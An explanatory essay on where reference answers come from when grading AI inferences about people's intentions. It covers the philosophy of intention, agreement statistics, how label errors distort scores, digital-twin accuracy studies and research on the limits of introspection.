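# Where ground truth comes from when grading AI inferences about human intentions

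## What it takes to grade an inference about someone's mind

An AI system infers an intention when it uses what a person has said or done to conclude what that person believes, wants or plans. Chatbots do this whenever a request is vague, and driver-assistance software does it when a pedestrian steps towards the kerb. Psychologists call this skill theory of mind in humans, and researchers use the same name when they test language models for it. Grading such an inference means comparing it with a record of what the person had in mind. Many papers call that record ground truth, but "reference answer" is the more careful term, because the record can be wrong and no instrument can read a plan or a belief directly to check it.

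Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at seven in the morning whether the 8:15 train is usually late. Two days earlier, she had asked it to tidy up her CV. The chatbot infers that she is travelling to a job interview. Grading that inference requires knowing whether she is.

One way to find out is to ask her. She says she is meeting a former colleague for coffee. She doesn't mention that the colleague's firm is hiring, perhaps because she doesn't think of the meeting that way. Her answer is a self-report, or first-party label, and the inference is wrong when graded against it.

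A tester could instead set the goal beforehand. It is too late to do that with this woman, so the tester recruits a man, gives him a card that says he has an interview at 9:30, and lets him ask the chatbot his own question. He happens to type the same words she did, and the system draws the same conclusion. This time the conclusion is right, because the card makes it true. The card supplies an experimenter-set truth, as does a belief that a tester writes into a story or a simulated user.

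Five strangers could read the woman's messages and say what they think she is doing. Four of them say she is commuting to work, as most people on an 8:15 train presumably are. Their majority answer is called an annotator consensus, or third-party label, and the inference is wrong again when graded against it. The last option, behavioural validation, is to observe what she does. Her son comes down with a fever at half past seven and she stays at home, so the record of the morning shows no journey.

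The four reference answers are coffee, an interview, a commute and no journey. The same inference is correct under one of them and wrong under the other three, though the system has not changed.

### What the word "intention" covers

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intention", which can refer to any link in a chain of goals. The woman plans to catch the 8:15 so that she can be in the city by half past nine and, beyond that, possibly find a new job. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for much of the later philosophy of action, shows how long such a chain can get. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's tank with poisoned water, which is killing the people who live there. Asking "why?" again brings out the next link. "Catching a train", "seeing a colleague" and "looking for work" may all be true of the woman at once, so a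 system can lose a point for a correct answer if the reference answer names a different link.

Her motive is whatever makes the goal attractive to her. She may dislike her manager, for example, or need the money. Two people can share a plan and a goal but differ in motive, and one person can have two motives without knowing which one led her to act.

"Intention" can also refer to what she wants to convey. She may be asking for a punctuality figure or, in effect, whether she should take an earlier train. Paul Grice's article *Meaning* (1957) tied a speaker's meaning to an intention that the speaker wants the hearer to recognise. This sense of intention should be the easiest for outsiders to get right, because she is trying to make it understood and can correct a hearer who misses it.

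Finally, her action depends on her beliefs, for instance that the meeting is at half past nine. If it was really at nine, someone who sees her walk in late may conclude that she did not care about being on time, when she did care but had the time wrong. Behaviour comes from beliefs and wants together, so a single act could be explained by many combinations of the two. What she does next is therefore good evidence about her plan, weaker evidence about her goal, and possibly none about her motive.

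### Agreement and correctness

If all five strangers had said "commuting", they would have agreed perfectly and been wrong. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Judges who share a stereotype can all misread a person in the same way, which makes their judgments highly reliable but not valid.

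Validity is a problem for whole tests as well as for single labels. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and counts as recognising itself if it reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or in children. Something similar can happen with language models, especially if developers keep updating a model on newly published test items, so that its scores rise while the way it works stays the same.

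Hu and colleagues also distinguish whether a model names the same mental state as people do, given the same observed action, from whether it gets there by the same computation. Test scores tend to conflate the two. When a model is graded on whether it agrees with people, the reference answer is itself an inference, so the model could match it every time and share every human mistake.

Three statistics are common in this research, and a small invented data set can illustrate the first two. In it, a hundred people ask a chatbot about trains. The system guesses whether each person is going to an interview, and each person later reports the purpose of the trip.

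| | System: interview | System: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: interview | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Person: something else | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The system and the people agree in 85 cases out of 100. That sounds good until one notices that a system that never guessed "interview" would have agreed in 80. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if each side kept its own proportions of "interview" and "something else" but handed them out at random:

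κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here the chance of both choosing "interview" is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the chance of both choosing "something else" is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so *p*ₑ is 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the two sides agree less often than expected by chance. Many papers describe values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", following a 1977 scale that Landis and Koch, who published it, admitted was arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If half the people had been going to interviews and the system had guessed "interview" half the time, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70, so kappas from data sets with very different mixtures of labels are hard to compare.

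F1 concentrates on one label, usually the rarer or more interesting one. Of the 15 people whom the system placed on their way to an interview, 10 said that they were, which gives a precision of 0.67. Of the 20 people who reported an interview, the system found 10, a recall of 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure when they are far apart:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

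The 75 cases in which both sides chose "something else" do not enter into it. A system that never guessed "interview" would score zero.

If we instead treat the system's guesses as the reference answers and test people's reports against them, precision and recall swap values, but F1 stays at 0.57 and kappa at 0.48. Neither F1 nor kappa can therefore show which side is right. We have to choose which side to treat as the truth before calculating the scores, and justify that choice some other way.

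The third statistic, the intraclass correlation, is for ratings on a numerical scale. Suppose several raters score, from 0 to 10, how worried each of fifty passengers was about being late. The scores vary partly because the passengers differ and partly because the raters disagree. In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the passengers. If those differences contribute a variance of 6 and the raters' disagreement adds 2, the correlation is 6/8, or 0.75. If the passengers were more alike and their differences contributed a variance of only 1, the same disagreement between raters would give a correlation of 1/3.

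Papers report several versions of this figure. Some ignore a constant difference between raters, such as one rater always scoring two points higher than the others, while other versions count it as disagreement. Some apply to a single rater's scores and others to a panel's average. In the first example, averaging four raters cuts the variance due to raters from 2 to 0.5 and raises the figure from 0.75 to 0.92. A second panel would then very probably produce similar averages, whether or not the passengers had been worried.

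### Whether there is a fact to be right about

Everything so far assumes that the woman has a definite intention, which a reference answer can describe correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether she does, and about whether she is the best authority on what it is.

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and that this knowledge works differently from a spectator's. In her example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If butter is on the list and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. Like the shopper, the woman whose son fell ill didn't do what she intended. She did intend to catch the 8:15, so an inference to that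 effect was true even though she never left the house. On Anscombe's view, a person's own word has a special standing for plans and goals, and a later failure to act does not refute it.

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *First Person Authority* (1984). He argued that hearers always have to interpret a speaker's words, whereas speakers generally cannot be wrong about what they mean by them, because someone who habitually misapplied their own words would leave hearers with nothing to interpret. We can therefore presume that people who sincerely say what they believe or want are right. But Davidson had allowed in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone with two reasons for an act, one more flattering than the other, can be wrong about which one caused it. Graders can therefore treat a sincere self-report as correct unless there is evidence against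 it, though less evidence is needed to overturn a report about motive.

The rival view is that people work out their own minds much as they work out other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, and lists attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions among the states most often said to be introspected. Peter Carruthers disputes that people introspect these attitudes. He argues that they can introspect their inner speech and mental images, but learn of their beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves. The woman's self-report would then be an inference, like the chatbot's guess, and its advantage would come from better evidence, since she has heard her own inner speech all week and remembers the colleague's phone call. An outsider with enough evidence could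 sometimes do better.

Scholars disagree about how far people can be wrong about their own minds. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments on people's explanations of their own choices did much to start the modern debate, doubted only that people know the causes of their attitudes and behaviour. They thought that people know the attitudes themselves with near certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that complete parity between knowing oneself and knowing others is probably impossible to defend. It also notes that, on almost any theory, introspection reaches only the present and the immediate past. When the woman explains on Thursday what she had in mind on Tuesday, she is relying on memory.

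Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that having a belief or desire means being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or desire. On this account, an intention is part of whatever interpretation best explains what a person does over time, so identifying it doesn't depend on inner access. Behavioural validation then comes closest to the facts, provided the record is long enough (one morning at home with a sick child is very little). A self-report is one more piece of behaviour to explain. If two interpretations predict behaviour equally well, Dennett thought no further fact could decide between them. A grader who agreed would have to accept either answer or drop the case.

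Paul Slovic's objection comes from experiments on choice. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a larger one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Which bet they seem to prefer depends on whether the experimenter asks them to choose or to name a price. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often have no ready-made preference and build one when asked. If the woman has not yet considered whether she wants a new job, asking her "are you looking for one?" may lead her to form an answer she didn't have before. A reference answer obtained this way is incomplete without the wording and timing of the question.

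These positions differ more in theory than in most practical cases. If someone asked the woman at seven whether she means to catch the 8:15, Anscombe, Davidson, Carruthers and Dennett would all give her answer a great deal of weight, for different reasons. Slovic's results give little reason to doubt her answer either, since she has already made up her mind about the train. The positions diverge on motives and on wants that she has not yet formed.

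### Intentions in European law and in OpenAI's Model Spec

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as any AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, are personal data that come from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The definition would cover a station camera with software that infers from faces who is planning to travel without a ticket, but not a chatbot that works only from the content of a typed question about a train. The definition is still in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's list of definitions in July 2026 but left this one unchanged.

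The Act gives little help with what an intention is. Its explanatory recital on the subject, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Recital 18*, gives eleven examples of "emotions or intentions", from happiness and sadness to contempt and amusement, and all eleven are emotions. Another recital, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*, raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion inference, including its limited reliability and the differences in how people express emotion across cultures and situations. It then warns of the dangers of systems that infer "emotions or intentions", but gives no separate evidence about intentions. The Act's ban on such systems in workplaces and schools is narrower than the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that, according to the Commission's guidelines, the ban refers only to inferring emotions.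 Anyone checking a vendor's claim that its cameras detect intentions would have to decide for themselves which kind of intention to test, and against what record.

For chatbots, the pressure comes from the companies that build them. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's stated reason is that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent, which the company calls "the foundation of this approach", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and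 other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer.

The Spec also warns about this ability. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement for the person's. The model should consider both what users seem to want now and how they might respond to more information or more time to think, but it should not treat its forecast of their decision as a decision they have already made. One of the Spec's examples is an angry email that the user might, on reflection, regret sending. OpenAI acknowledges, according to Newsroom America, that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Measuring the shortfall would require a reference answer for what users intend, but in the email example, the user's request and any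 later regret would give opposite answers.

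## How errors in the reference answer change a score

A score can still be informative when some of the reference answers are wrong. The distortion depends on how many are wrong and whether the system gives the same wrong answers.

### When labels and system err independently

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone asking about trains is on the way to an interview. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right about the person, and *e* the share in which the reference answer is wrong. The system scores a point whenever it matches the reference answer. That happens when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must be the same. If the mistakes fall independently of each other, both are right with probability *a*(1 − *e*) and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, so

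observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose 15 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time matches a correct reference answer in 80.75 per cent of cases and an incorrect one in 0.75 per cent, for a score of 81.5 per cent. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 71 per cent. Both scores are lower than the systems' true accuracy, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 15 points to 10.5.

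The right-hand side equals *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), so label errors multiply the difference between any two systems' scores by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.7. The better system still scores higher on average, but if each system has its own sample of cases, a tester needs about three and a half times as many cases to detect this gap as with perfect labels. This is partly because the gap is narrower and partly because scores closer to 50 per cent vary more from sample to sample.

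The formula changes a little when there are more than two options, because a wrong guess and a wrong label will often differ. With four options and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, the two systems would score 81 and 69 per cent. The formula also assumes that labels are wrong equally often in both directions, which may not hold for intentions. People probably conceal a job interview more often than they invent one. If 20 people in 100 are going to interviews and 5 of them say they are meeting a friend, a system that is always right scores 95 per cent, but a quarter of its "interview" guesses are marked wrong.

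Turning the formula round gives the true accuracy:

*a* = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

This works only if the tester knows *e*. A score of 71 per cent implies a true accuracy of 73 per cent if 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, 80 per cent if 15 per cent are, 92 per cent if 25 per cent are, and 100 per cent if 29 per cent are. Without some idea of *e*, the true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 71 to 100 per cent. Measuring *e* requires a better record of what people had in mind. If the tester had that record for every case, they would grade against it instead, but having it for a small sample is enough to estimate *e* roughly. Statistical methods that combine several imperfect sources can sometimes provide an estimate too.

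### When they make the same mistakes

When outsiders wrote the labels, their errors and the system's are unlikely to be independent, because the annotators and the system read the same messages and lack the same facts. A language model trained on what people write could also easily have learned the expectation that led four of the five strangers to answer "commuting".

Let *c* be the share of cases in which the system and the label are both wrong. Both are then right in a share *a* − *e* + *c*, and

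observed accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*c*

The 2 is there because moving one of the system's mistakes from a correctly labeled case to a mislabeled one turns two mismatches into two matches.

With *e* still at 0.15, a system that reproduces all the labels' mistakes and makes no others scores 100 per cent, although it is right only 85 per cent of the time. A system that is always right scores 85 per cent. Anyone choosing between them by score would choose the wrong one, and a developer who corrected all of the first system's mistakes would see its score fall by 15 percentage points.

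A system can outscore a perfect one without copying all of the labels' mistakes. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 65 per cent if it shares none of those mistakes and 95 per cent if it shares them all. It overtakes the perfect system once it shares more than two-thirds of them. Adding test cases only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Occasionally the arithmetic shows that the mistakes cannot have been independent. With *e* at 0.15, for example, the inverse formula turns a score of 100 per cent into a true accuracy of 121 per cent, which is impossible. But a score of 82 per cent looks ordinary and could come from either independent or dependent mistakes.

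### Spearman's correction for noisy ratings

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure of success is a correlation, and random error in the ratings pulls it towards zero. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to undo this effect, known as attenuation. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

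corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a system estimates how worried each passenger is about being late, and its estimates correlate 0.36 with the passengers' own ratings. When the passengers rate themselves again, their two sets of ratings correlate 0.64. When the system runs again, its two sets of estimates correlate 0.81. We can estimate what the correlation between the system's estimates and the passengers' ratings would be without random error by dividing 0.36 by the square root of 0.64 × 0.81, which is 0.72. The result is 0.50.

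Those error-free measures aren't available in practice, though, and the system's actual estimates correlate 0.36 with what passengers report. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats a warning from an earlier review that the correction does not improve the measures and is no substitute for measuring precisely.

Spearman's formula also treats error as random. If a passenger is embarrassed about worrying and gives a 2 every time when the honest answer is 7, her two ratings agree. She therefore counts as perfectly reliable, and the correction cannot remove her error.

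### People's own consistency as a ceiling

If people do not give the same answer twice, no system can be expected to predict their answers perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest score a predictor could then be expected to reach, and researchers usually estimate it by asking people the same questions again. Researchers now commonly compare digital twins against it. These are language models given a large amount of information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

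In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States more than 500 questions over three waves. A fourth wave, which opened two weeks after the third, repeated 88 of them. These came from 16 experiments on biases in judgement, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, and from a study in which people chose whether to buy 40 products at given prices. To create each person's twin, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that person's remaining answers as text and had it predict the answers to those 88 questions. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy was whether the predicted answer matched the person's. For a scale, it was 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the scale's range, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83.

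People matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72 per cent. The twins reached 71.72 per cent, which is about 87.7 per cent of the human figure.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing scored 59.17 per cent on the same questions, which is 72 per cent of the human figure. The twins covered 56 per cent of the distance between random guessing and human consistency.

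A very good twin could also score more than 100 per cent of human consistency without anything having gone wrong. Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions depart from their settled view a tenth of the time, at random. Two answers from the same person to the same question will then match in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of cases. A predictor that knew every settled view would match 90 per cent of the answers, because only one side of the comparison would contain noise.

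The best-known figure of this kind is 85 per cent, from the 2024 version of a study that simulated people using in-depth interviews. The simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, 85 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by the researchers, repeats the figure. The November 2026 version of the study, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a new model and reports new numbers. The 1,052 participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations built from interviews reached 69.4 per cent, which is 87 per cent of human consistency, and adding survey answers raised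 that to 72.8 per cent, or 92 per cent of human consistency. Simulations that received only demographic facts scored 60.4 per cent, which is still 76 per cent of human consistency.

A ceiling based on how consistently people repeat their answers does not show whether those answers are true. If the woman on the 8:15 is looking for a job but says "coffee" both today and in two weeks, a twin that predicts "coffee" reaches the ceiling, and one that correctly infers she is looking for a job scores zero.

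Personality questionnaires can contain errors that retesting does not reveal. Park and colleagues found that participants' scores on the five standard personality traits correlated 0.95 over two weeks, so Spearman's correction raised the best simulations' correlation with participants only from 0.86 to 0.88. But people can flatter themselves as consistently as others answer candidly. In the Twin-2K-500 data, self-rated agreeableness correlated 0.45 with a scale that measures the tendency to describe oneself in socially approved terms. Some people who rated themselves as highly agreeable may really be so, but retesting cannot distinguish them from those who flattered themselves. This does little harm if the twin is meant to predict survey answers, but it matters a good deal if someone cites the score as evidence that the twin accurately represents what a person is like or wants.

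### Scoring well by knowing what most people want

A system can also do well without any information about the individual. Suppose 100 people each paste an irritable email into a chatbot and type "fix this". Ninety want the grammar corrected and ten want the email to sound calmer. A system that always assumes the person wants the grammar corrected is right 90 per cent of the time. Another system reads each email and identifies six of the ten people who want a calmer tone, but wrongly infers that five of the other ninety want one too, so it is right 91 per cent of the time.

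A system that distinguishes between users scores 91 per cent, one point more than a system that makes the same guess for everyone. Comparing a system's score with the score for always giving the most common answer, or the average answer when the answers are ratings, shows how small this gain is. Cohen's kappa separates the two systems more clearly, at 0 for the fixed guess and 0.52 for the system that distinguishes between users. Shuffling the predictions so that each person gets somebody else's also reveals the difference, because the fixed guess still scores 90 per cent while the other system falls to about 81.

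The fixed guess worked well for the ninety people who wanted their grammar corrected. A chatbot that didn't know what people usually want would be exasperating, but knowing what is usual is different from knowing what the person typing wants.

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when studies of empathy commonly asked a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would and treated a close match as a sign of insight. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed by algebra that such a score mixes several different abilities. He published the analysis in a journal the following year, and psychologists usually cite the 1955 version. Write *y*ₒᵢ for the judge's prediction of person *o*'s answer to item *i*, and *x*ₒᵢ for the actual answer. A bar denotes an average, over everything if it has no subscript and otherwise for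 one person or one item. The error then splits into four parts:

*y*ₒᵢ − *x*ₒᵢ = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (*y*′ₒᵢ − *x*′ₒᵢ)

The primes mark what is left of an answer after subtracting the general level, the person's level and the item's level. The cross-products cancel when the squared error is averaged over all people and items, so the total squared error is the sum of four components.

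| Component | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How high answers are overall |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers in general |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items get higher answers from people in general |
| Differential accuracy | How a particular person departs from the norm on a particular item |

"Stereotype" here means a norm for the group and doesn't imply prejudice. A judge can score well by predicting only this norm. Suppose two passengers rate their worry about being late and their wish for a quick answer on scales from 0 to 10. One gives 3 and 9, and the other gives 5 and 7. A judge who predicts the averages, 4 and 8, for both passengers misses every answer by one point, which is 90 per cent accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 measure. All of the error is in the fourth component, differential accuracy, because it is the only component in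 which these two passengers differ.

Cronbach tried the method on eight applicants for interviewing jobs, who had interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to a short questionnaire. Their predictions of which items would get higher answers correlated about 0.7 with the actual answers, on average. Their predictions of how people would differ from one another had generally low, though positive, correlations. He offered the numbers only as an illustration because there were just eight people and eight items.

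His algebra also shows that weak insight can make predictions worse. Suppose a teacher guesses her pupils' IQs, gets the class average right, and makes guesses that correlate 0.4 with the real scores. If the real scores have a standard deviation *σ* and her guesses a standard deviation *s*, her mean squared error is *σ*² + *s*² − 2(0.4)*σs*. When *σ* is 16, her error is 307 if she spreads her guesses as widely as the real scores, but 256 if she gives every pupil the class average. Her error is lowest, at 215, if she spreads her guesses 0.4 times as widely as the real scores. A judge who can partly distinguish people but exaggerates the differences may therefore score worse than one who ignores them. Any accuracy measure based on distance has this property to some extent, so a low score does not prove an absence of insight either.

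### How well digital twins tell people apart

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 returning Twin-2K-500 participants, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They registered 164 outcomes in advance. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant's "digital twin", using different amounts of information about that person. Besides accuracy, the researchers computed a correlation across people for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

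| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using more than 500 answers about a person raised accuracy by 0.014 over using no personal information, and the difference in accuracy from using demographic facts alone was not statistically significant. The correlation improved, but to a level the researchers call modest. The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question. Accuracy and correlation can change separately. If two people answer 2 and 4, AI twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also one point off, but they put the people in the right order.

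Noise in people's answers doesn't explain much of this low correlation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate how stable people's answers are after subtracting the average answer to each question, and found a retest correlation of 0.61. If answers to the new studies' questions were about as stable, Spearman's correction for noise in the human answers would raise the correlation from 0.20 to only about 0.25.

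Ahn and colleagues also ran a comparison that the original Twin-2K-500 evaluation lacked. They predicted each person's answer with the average of other participants' answers to the same question, without using any information about that person. In their reconstruction of the original test, this baseline scored 75.56 per cent and the twins scored 72.65 per cent. As shares of human consistency, these scores are 92.6 and 89.0 per cent. The baseline also scored higher in three other data sets.

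The comparison is a fair test of what the accuracy score measures. A twin's score of 88 or 89 per cent of the ceiling cannot be evidence that it knows about individuals if a predictor without that knowledge scores higher. The comparison is a little unfair to twins as a product, because the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, and twins are appealing because they could answer questions nobody has been asked.

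Their breakdown of the answers is similar to Cronbach's but separates out noise. Of the variation that remained after subtracting the average answer to each question, 38.8 per cent was noise and 6.4 per cent came from some people giving higher answers overall. The other 54.8 per cent was stable and specific to the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of that last part, though people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

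The twins did recover a small amount of real variation between people. When Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants in the newer studies, the share of variation that the twins explained fell from 4.44 per cent to almost nothing. Cronbach's rule helps to explain how such twins can still be less accurate than the average answer. In the best configuration that Peng and colleagues tested, the correlation between predictions and answers across people was 0.23, so the predictions should have been spread about a quarter as widely as the answers. For a typical question they were spread 63 per cent as widely, which makes the squared error about a tenth larger than if every twin gave the average answer.

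Training the model on human answers widened the spread to 93 per cent, close to the human level, but the predictions then contained less information about individuals than before. A realistic range of answers therefore doesn't show that the model has matched them to the right people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, where they examined whether twins could replace some of the participants in an experiment. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about which people differed from the average. A sample of real answers could correct the average error but didn't supply that information.

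Averages over people can hide the same weakness. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read a person's Facebook posts and complete a personality questionnaire as that person. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them. They did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait, for whom an average answer is nearly right, and were unreliable for people with very high or very low scores.

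The newest results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their demographic simulations behaved much as the critics describe. Their answers matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75 per cent of the time, but matched those of the person they stood for only 61 per cent of the time. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys matched the simulation with no personal information 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time, so they did pick up something particular to the person. How much they pick up probably depends on the kind of question. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one in ten survey items and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins recovered far more individual information on questions about support for policies than on their other questions, many of which had no obvious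 connection with anything in the person's record.

The gains disappeared when participants played economic games for real money. None of the simulations Park and colleagues built by prompting a model predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did, however much participants had said about themselves. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how those translate into behaviour when something is at stake.

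## Can people report what they intended and why?

People can also misunderstand themselves, and an interview transcript will then contain the same mistake. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how often this happens.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Asked why they did something, people work out what would plausibly lead a person to do it, using theories of behaviour they share with everyone around them, rather than looking back at the process itself. Their answer will be right if the real cause happens to be a plausible one, but an outsider could have given the same answer.

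### Stockings, detergent and a spilled cup of coffee

In the best-known of their experiments, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

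In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

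That may have been true for some of them. If 10 students in 100 would have said "Tide" without the cue and 20 in 100 said it with the cue, the cue made no difference to about half of the 20, and nobody can tell which half. When the researchers asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But these answers did not match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the cue was estimated to have influenced.

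The argument that people's explanations are no better than an outsider's rests mainly on a third experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file included particular facts, such as that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of five factors had affected each rating. Because the researchers had varied these factors, they could calculate the actual average effect of each one on the ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings of someone.

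| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, both groups did badly in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. This standard is useful to anyone who collects labels, whatever they think about introspection, because asking people to explain their choices gains nothing if strangers can explain them as accurately.

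Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know better than an observer not only their attitudes but also what they are attending to, what they plan and whether they were pursuing a particular intention. They also said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. On their account, the woman who asked about the 8:15 could easily be mistaken about why her former colleague's invitation appealed to her, but she would know that she meant to catch the train.

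### What critics made of these experiments

The boundary between what people can and cannot report is hard to find. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined their distinction between mental content, which people can report, and mental process, which they cannot. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report that 7 times 45 is 315, that 10 times 45 is 450, and that the total is 765. Nisbett and Wilson would call these intermediate results content. Yet a full list of them describes how the person did the calculation, in as much detail as most people would want.

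Smith and Miller objected in a 1978 reply that this made the claim impossible to falsify. Any correct report can be reclassified as content or attributed to a theory that happened to be right. The same difficulty affects motives. "I want a new job" reports a desire, which is content, but "I accepted the invitation because I want a new job" is a claim about a process. The woman could be right that she wants a new job but wrong that this is why she accepted.

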